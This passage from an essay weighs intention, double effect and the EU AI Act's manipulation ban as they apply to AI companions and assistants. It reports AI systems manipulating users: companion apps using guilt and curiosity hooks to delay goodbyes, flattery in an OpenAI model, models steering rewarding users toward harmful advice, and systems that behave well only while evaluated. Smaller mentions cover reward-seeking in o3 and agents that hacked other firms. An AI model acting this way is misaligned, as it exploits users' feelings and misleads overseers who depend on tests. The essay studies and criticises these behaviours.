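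Commercial advice based on the study tends to miss this. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas suggested that app makers consider dropping some or all of the tactics, because some carry long-term risks such as lost customers and lawsuits. msg global's *Manipulative tactics of AI chatbots*, from a company where one of the study's authors works, recommends using polite prompts that appeal to curiosity instead of coercive ones. Users would be less angry, which is a real reduction in harm. But the curiosity hook held people longest, and it did not make them more inclined to quit the app. Harvard's summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate them are less susceptible to the hook. A company that follows msg global's advice may therefore end up using the replies its users are least able to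 resist.

### Instruction, training or imitation

De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the apps came to behave this way. An operator may have instructed the model to delay goodbyes. Training that rewards long sessions may have produced the behavior without anyone asking for it, just as training on users' thumbs-up ratings seems to have helped produce flattery in OpenAI's model. Or the model may be reproducing a pattern from the human writing it was trained on, in which friends and lovers protest when someone leaves.

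An instruction would be the easiest to detect, because an investigator could read the operator's standing instructions, then run the same model without them and see whether the protests stop.

To detect the influence of training, an investigator would need versions of the model saved before and after the company began rewarding engagement. If training had an influence, the later version should protest more often, and the most effective kinds of protest should increase the most. The audit offers a little evidence against strong training for engagement, because "premature exit" replies were more than twice as common as the curiosity hook but produced about a quarter as many messages in the experiment. A system trained hard on session length should use the curiosity hook more, unless the apps' regular users respond differently from the participants.

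If imitation is the cause, a model that has never had engagement training should protest about as often when it plays the same character, and a jealous lover should protest more than a librarian. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so part of the high rate on PolyBuzz and Talkie may reflect what their users like. The companies would still be partly responsible, because they decide what to promote.

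The method Højmark and colleagues used to study reward-seeking could help researchers tell whether a model protests at goodbyes to achieve an aim or out of habit. If it protested only after researchers had trained it to believe that its grader rewards long sessions, it would be doing so for the reward.

The verdict depends partly on why a companion app discourages users from leaving. An operator that instructs it to do so intends to keep users from leaving and uses their feelings to do it. If the behaviour comes from engagement training, users' feelings may be a means that nobody chose. If it comes from imitation alone, the longer session begins as a side effect, and the company mainly fails the requirement to minimise harm. The results for Flourish show that a companion can simply say goodbye, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways for its results to explain their behaviour.

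### When a firm intends something

A company's employees may want and know different things, but its intentions can still show in the instructions it gives, what it measures and what it does when it learns of a problem.

Suppose a company tests two versions of its companion and keeps whichever produces longer sessions, and none of its staff has read the conversations in which users say goodbye. Under the fixed-outcome test, the company intends the longer sessions, because it would have no reason to prefer the winning version if both were certain to produce equally long sessions. It does not yet intend the anger or guilt that lengthens them, because nobody there knows about it. This may happen in practice, since according to msg global, De Freitas thinks companies may not always realise what their chatbots are doing.

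Such ignorance is hard to maintain. Voinea and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot fully control what their chatbots say but are still morally responsible for foreseeable harm, because they can monitor how people use the chatbots and change them after release. A company that tracks every session's length but never asks why some are longer has failed to take due care. The five companies have had reason to investigate since 2025, when De Freitas and colleagues published their results for each app by name.

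A company's next actions are better evidence of its intentions than its announcements. A company that leaves the replies in place because changing the model is expensive may merely foresee their effect, but one that leaves them because removing them would shorten sessions intends the effect as a means. Removing the lines that annoy people while keeping the curiosity hooks would be especially strong evidence, because it would show that the company understood how each worked and chose to keep the ones that made money.

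### Quinn's distinction and its critics

Perhaps nobody at a companion company wants users to suffer, and perhaps the company earns nothing from their discomfort. Quinn's version of double effect, used earlier to assess the campaign group's writing tool, still applies, because it concerns whether an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in its plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn calls this direct agency and contrasts it with indirect agency, in which the agent does not intend to involve them, or does intend to but their involvement does not contribute to the harm.

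A company that has its companion app keep users from leaving engages in direct agency. It wants them in the conversation because their presence earns money, and keeping them there angers them or takes up their evening. By contrast, Replika's removal of its erotic role-play feature was indirect agency, unless the company had some use for users' continued involvement in the loss. This is so even though the removal may have hurt users more than any delayed goodbye. Quinn would require a greater benefit to justify harm from a delayed goodbye than to justify equal harm from the removal.

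Shelly Kagan extends the objection about the soldier and the grenade by noting that if someone else pushed the soldier onto it to save the others, everyone would say that person intended the harm to the soldier as a means. The encyclopedia argues that a soldier who jumps must then also intend the harm to himself as a means, yet people admire him. It adds that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation and a parent who throws a child from a burning building both deliberately expose someone to a risk for a good end, and seem right to do so. If direct agency is often permissible, the distinction between direct and indirect agency cannot by itself explain why it is wrong to keep a user from leaving.

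In a related criticism, Alison McIntyre and others argue that once someone states the specific principle that permits a certain kind of harm, that principle provides the whole justification and double effect adds nothing. For surgery, the principle might be that the patient has agreed and stands to gain. On this view, the companion app's behavior is wrong simply because the user has just said they are leaving and gains nothing by staying.

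Consent and benefit do explain most of the difference between the surgeon and the app, and anyone who rejects Quinn can still condemn the app on those grounds. But Replika's users did not consent to losing the feature, and many apparently gained nothing from losing it. So if delaying a goodbye is harder to justify than removing a feature, when both do the same amount of harm, consent and benefit do not explain why. Quinn's explanation is that the delay treats the user's presence as something for the company to use. His distinction is also practical to apply, because an outsider can often see that a company profits from keeping people in a conversation without knowing whether anyone at the company wants them to feel guilty.

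A broader worry about Quinn's test is that nearly all businesses involve people in order to profit from them. A restaurant needs diners, and some of them eat more than is good for them. The test would count some of this as direct agency too, but diners choose to come and generally enjoy the meal, which is a considerable offsetting benefit. A companion app that keeps users from leaving is more like a waiter who hides a customer's coat to make them stay.

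### Whether the comfort needs the attachment

Companies that make companion apps can say that their products relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that conversations with AI companions do reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. That is a substantial good for someone with nobody else to talk to, and it might outweigh a few awkward goodbyes.

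Under double effect, it also matters how the good comes about. If people feel better because a companion listens attentively, they can get that benefit in one conversation and leave when they like. The GPT-3 experiment that Tappin describes supports this, since people felt less lonely after 15 minutes of talk, before they could have become attached to anything. In one part of the loneliness research, 314 people talked to a companion for a fixed 15 minutes every day for a week. Companions therefore seem able to comfort people without delaying their goodbyes, so a company cannot use the comfort to justify the delay.

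The doctrine is harder to apply when the attachment itself comforts the user. Some people want a companion that misses them, and feel less alone because the app says it does. If they welcome the attachment on reflection, it is not a bad effect and needs no justification. If their relief depends on a need for the app that they wish they did not have, the bad effect is the means to the good one, which the means condition forbids. Nobody has yet measured how many users are in each position. Doing so would require studies lasting months, because a person who is glad of the attachment now may regret it six months later.

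In the meantime, the best guide is what users say they want. A companion can ask early on whether a user likes drawn-out goodbyes, and the operator can make brief ones the default. A user who chooses the clinging version has agreed to a performance and can switch it off. Other users get the same company from a warm reply that says the conversation was enjoyable and lets it end. If an operator finds such replies too costly because sessions get shorter, some of its revenue was coming from people who were trying to leave.

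## Rules that judge influence by its effect, and whether intention matters

Whether a companion app is wrong to delay goodbyes depends partly on why it does so, and regulators can rarely see a company's reasons. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids this problem. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in a seriously harmful way, so a company can break the law without meaning to influence anyone.

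In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the fullest official account of the ban, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. Because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly.

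In the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a "deployer" uses one. These terms do not quite match "developer" and "operator". For example, a firm that builds a companion app on another company's model and sells it under its own name would normally be the app's provider.

### The ban clause by clause

The European Commission divides the ban into four conditions:

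1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

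The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of its conditions hold and there is a plausible causal link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm. A system that doesn't meet one of the conditions falls outside the ban, though other laws may still apply to it. Double effect also has four conditions, but an act that fails any one of them is wrong.

Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly for anyone to notice. A text-only chatbot is more likely to use manipulative or deceptive techniques. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities, for example by tailoring messages to a person's weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates the voice of someone's relative.

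The Commission applies the word "purposefully", which seems to require intention, to the technique and not to anyone's state of mind, so it is enough that the technique "objectively" aims to undermine people's free choice. A system may learn manipulation from its training data, or because manipulation wins approval from the people whose feedback trains it. Something close to the second seems to have happened when ChatGPT learned to flatter. The ban does not apply to incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any likely significant harm. The Commission is similarly lenient about chatbots that make things up by mistake, particularly if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

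According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the third condition originally covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and "effect" was added later. The Commission illustrates the change with a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities to get them to exercise without rest or water, at a realistic risk of a heart attack, the ban applies unless the provider took adequate precautions.

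The objective can also belong to the system itself, since the Act defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". An authority could therefore find that a chatbot has a manipulative objective without deciding whether it has a mind.

Authorities normally judge whether a technique impairs decisions by considering its effect on an average member of the group it targets. This test would miss a model like the one Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained, which gave harmful advice only to the few simulated users who rewarded it. But the Commission allows authorities to consider the effect on particular people when a system personalises its influence. Article 5(1)(b) also protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness does not count as one of these vulnerabilities, though exploiting it may still fall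 under Article 5(1)(a).

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends partly on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However, the Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. A writing assistant that shifts millions of people's opinions slightly would therefore probably fall outside the rule, even if the combined shift could change an election. A companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent is more likely to be covered, and the Commission gives such an app as an example of potentially significant psychological harm.

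Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, expects the ban to miss another kind of gradual harm, in which a chatbot could worsen someone's mental health over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act does cover harm that accumulates, but an authority would have to attribute the decline to the chatbot rather than to something else in the person's life. The Commission accepts that providers cannot foresee a depression that has other causes.

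### Persuasion that remains lawful

The ban does not apply to what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion, which is open about its objectives, gives people accurate information and leaves them able to weigh it. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Even a subliminal technique can be acceptable if users know about it and have agreed to it, for instance in a language course. Advertising is not manipulative in itself. The Commission adds that manipulators often aim to benefit at the other person's expense, so a company's aims can still help an authority tell manipulation from persuasion.

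A chatbot that openly argues with good evidence against the theory that the moon landings were faked is clearly using lawful persuasion. If it argues for the theory with invented evidence, it uses a deceptive technique, but the ban may still not cover it, since doubting the moon landings is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. Under double effect, inventing evidence fails the act condition no matter how little harm it does.

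Two of the Commission's other exemptions show more clearly how the ban differs from double effect. In the first, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission reasons that the stress of quitting is temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the benefit to health. This applies the proportionality condition soundly to the stress, but it does not justify the subliminal influence. Unless the smokers agreed to such techniques, the chatbot bypasses their judgement, which is plausibly a bad kind of act.

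The other exemption is for simulated phishing messages that teach people to recognise fraud. The exercise works only if people briefly believe the message is real, so a false belief is the means to the lesson. A strict means condition would forbid the exercise, which most people would find excessive. The weaker version of double effect gives a better answer, because it allows small harms as means when the reason is good enough.

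### What survives of double effect

Much like the act condition, the list of techniques identifies kinds of influence that are objectionable regardless of intention, as Aquinas did in his discussion of scandal.

The third condition of the ban requires either an intention to distort behaviour or the effect of distorting it. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the significant harm does not have to be intentional.

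The ban has no means condition. An authority must trace the harm to the technique, but it does not have to ask whether the company's benefit depended on the harm. The ban therefore treats a company that profits from its users' distress the same as one that carelessly allows equal distress and gains nothing from it.

Article 5(1)(a) uses a threshold of significant harm instead of a proportionality test. It does not require a company to have a good reason for manipulating people when the harm falls below that threshold, and it makes no exception above the threshold for systems that do a great deal of good. However, the smoking example shows that benefits can affect whether a harm counts as significant.

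The requirement to minimise harm, which is absent from Mangan's list, becomes much more important. The European Commission considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what the company did to prevent it. It recommends that companies explain their system's limits clearly, give users controls and follow industry standards. A developer that has measured a harmful effect and done nothing to reduce it is in a weak position under this approach, even if it sincerely regrets the effect.

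Because the ban depends on significant harm, it does not address what many philosophers consider wrong with manipulation itself. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion and harm caused by the process. It defines manipulative output as output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This definition does not require intention, although Daniel Susser, one of the paper's authors, had earlier co-written a definition on which manipulation is intentional and covert.

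They also point out that good reasoning can have bad results. Sound evidence may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when they have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Under a rule based only on effects, whoever gave the advice would be at fault. Article 5(1)(a) would not apply, because it requires a manipulative technique as well as a harm.

### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

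In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the amendment left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged and added two prohibitions to the list, one on sexual or intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

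These bans do not concern persuasion, but their treatment of intention is more careful than Article 5(1)(a)'s. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks them if making it is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

The same division would suit influence on users. If an operator tells a writing assistant to favour one side of an issue, an investigator can find the operator's purpose in the instruction. A developer foresees many effects on users but intends few of them, so its precautions are a better guide than its intentions to whether it has behaved acceptably.

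Enforcement has been slow. The bans took effect in February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from August, and OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in between. About a year after the bans began, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first test of the EU's AI rules. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The investigation does not concern influence on users, so its outcome is unlikely to settle how far Article 5(1)(a) reaches.

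### What developers ask of their own models

Developers' published standards cover influence far too slight to fall under the EU's ban. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the constitution as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic argues that publishing it helps people see which of Claude's behaviours are intended. This makes it harder for the company to change its account of an unwelcome effect later, though publication does not show that the training worked.

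The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution addresses manipulation largely by restricting the methods Claude may use to influence people. Claude may not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason, and it may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The honesty rules also cover false impressions that Claude deliberately creates with true statements or selective framing (paltering), which a check of individual claims would miss.

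The same document says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch the campaign group's writing assistant, which could not easily tell users that it was choosing its suggestions to change their votes. The test would be less useful against flattery, because a model that praises people from habit has no hidden aim to disclose. It could also miss harmful advice. The models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained wrote reasoning that presented such advice as being for the user's own good, and a model that believed this reasoning could comfortably disclose it.

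OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, emphasised aims more in its 2025 versions. The assistant must not pursue its own agenda by steering users, whether through manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selectively emphasising viewpoints. This rule comes closest to the intention condition, and it is the hardest part of the document for outsiders to check.

The Model Spec's rule on sycophancy is easier to check because it concerns the content of answers. The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, so a tester can ask about a disputed claim once as a believer and once as a sceptic and compare the replies. Under the Model Spec's guidance on autonomy, the assistant should voice its concerns about a user's plan but leave the decision to the user. This limits the means the assistant may use, even when it would be right about the outcome.

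None of these rules supplies the weighing that the proportionality condition requires. Both companies leave much of that to the model's judgement.

### The pilot who asks for advice

If a law can apply without regard to intention, perhaps moral rules can too. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued for this in *Self-Defense* (1991). A pilot ordered to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital asks whether he may do it. Thomson thinks it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on his intention. In her view, he should think about the war, the factory and the children, and has no reason to examine his own intentions. If he would drop the bombs in order to kill the children, he is a bad person, but whether the bombing is permissible is a separate question.

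T. M. Scanlon develops the argument in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). People can use a moral principle to decide what to do, by identifying the considerations for and against an act, or to criticise afterwards how somebody decided. For Scanlon, intentions usually matter only to the criticism. He still condemns the terror bomber, but his reason is that demoralising a population by killing civilians is not the kind of military advantage that can justify their deaths. Anyone who knows the facts of the raid can raise this objection, whatever the bomber intends.

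The objection has some force in the finasteride case. It is hard to see why the same true answer should be permissible from the pharmacy's assistant and impermissible from the rival firm's. Thomson could say that the rival firm has shown bad character but that its assistant did nothing wrong in that reply. The wrong seems to lie in the firm's instruction, which would lead the assistant to give other people worse answers.

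In *Defending Double Effect* (2011), Ralph Wedgwood argues that there is normally a stronger reason against an act if its bad effect is intended, because people are more closely involved, as agents, in what they intend than in what they merely foresee. A defender of the doctrine can also reply to Thomson that the pilot is choosing a plan as well as a bombing run, and that his aim is part of the plan. Michael Bratman illustrated the difference this makes with a case in which another operation under consideration would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. A terror bomber has to oppose that operation because it would ruin his raid, while a tactical bomber has no such reason to oppose it.

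Thomson can agree with Bratman. Bratman's example shows that an intention affects what the bomber does next, and she can judge each of those later acts without giving the intention any weight of its own.

In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless offer a reply that goes further. They defend a version of Quinn's principle based on people's right not to be used for someone else's purposes in a way that harms them. If there is such a right, intention is more than a clue to later conduct, because whether a company is using someone depends on what it is trying to achieve. The European Commission appeals to a similar idea when it says the bans should stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". But the provision itself contains no test of whether a company is using anyone.

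### When someone has chosen the aim

Thomson's example is persuasive partly because it would be odd for the pilot to examine his own motives before deciding. He could do little about them anyway, since people cannot usually adopt a motive at will. A developer, however, can investigate a model's aims as it would any other property of a product, and can partly choose them through training. It is ordinary to ask before a release whether a model should aim to inform its users or to please them.

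The choice is only partial, as the CoinRun program that ran past the coin shows. But it matters because nobody can write a rule for every conversation. Anthropic explains in *Claude's Constitution* that it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because judgement can adapt to new situations. It acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder for others to evaluate, and it sees a stronger case for rules where errors would be severe or judgement may not be robust. A developer that takes this approach relies on the model's aims to produce acceptable behaviour in situations its specific instructions don't cover.

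Two models might give the same answers throughout testing, one because it aims to inform and the other because informative answers happen to score well. Their answers would differ when a user's approval depended on a falsehood that no tester had thought of. The Commission's examples of deception include a system that learns to recognise an evaluation, behaves well until it is over and then resumes its bad behaviour. The system's effects during the test would not reveal this problem, but evidence about its aims might. The o3 model studied by Højmark and colleagues would similarly have misled a developer who observed it only while it held one belief about its grader.

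Aims therefore bear on whether a developer may release a model, but this does not refute Thomson or Scanlon. Scanlon allows intentions to matter indirectly when they help to predict what an agent will do. To test whether they matter in any other way, we need an example with no later behaviour to predict. Suppose two models each answer a single question and their developers then delete them. Both give the same true and carefully worded answer, one to inform the user and the other to score well. The second model's user seems to have nothing to complain about. We could at least criticise a human adviser's character, but it is doubtful that a model has one. The intention behind a model's reply therefore seems to matter only as evidence about its other replies.

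The case for giving intention its own weight is stronger when the aim belongs to a person or a company. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant and the rival firm's each give only one answer about finasteride, and the two users are equally upset. Nelkin and Rickless could say that the rival firm has used its user, who therefore has a complaint that the pharmacy's user does not. The difference cannot come from what the firm's intention predicts about later replies, because there are none. Thomson would answer that the complaint is about the company's character, but a user who learned the truth would probably feel wronged by what the company did to them, and that reaction is reasonable.

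A regulator seldom has to settle whether a bad aim is wrong in itself or only a sign of likely harm. Real assistants answer similar questions millions of times, so an aim that would lead a model to mislead some users counts against releasing it either way. How much the aim should count depends on how well anyone can identify it. The fixed-outcome tests of GPT-4 sometimes failed to distinguish an aim from a reaction to an extra sentence, so a good result on such a test should not outweigh measured harm to users.
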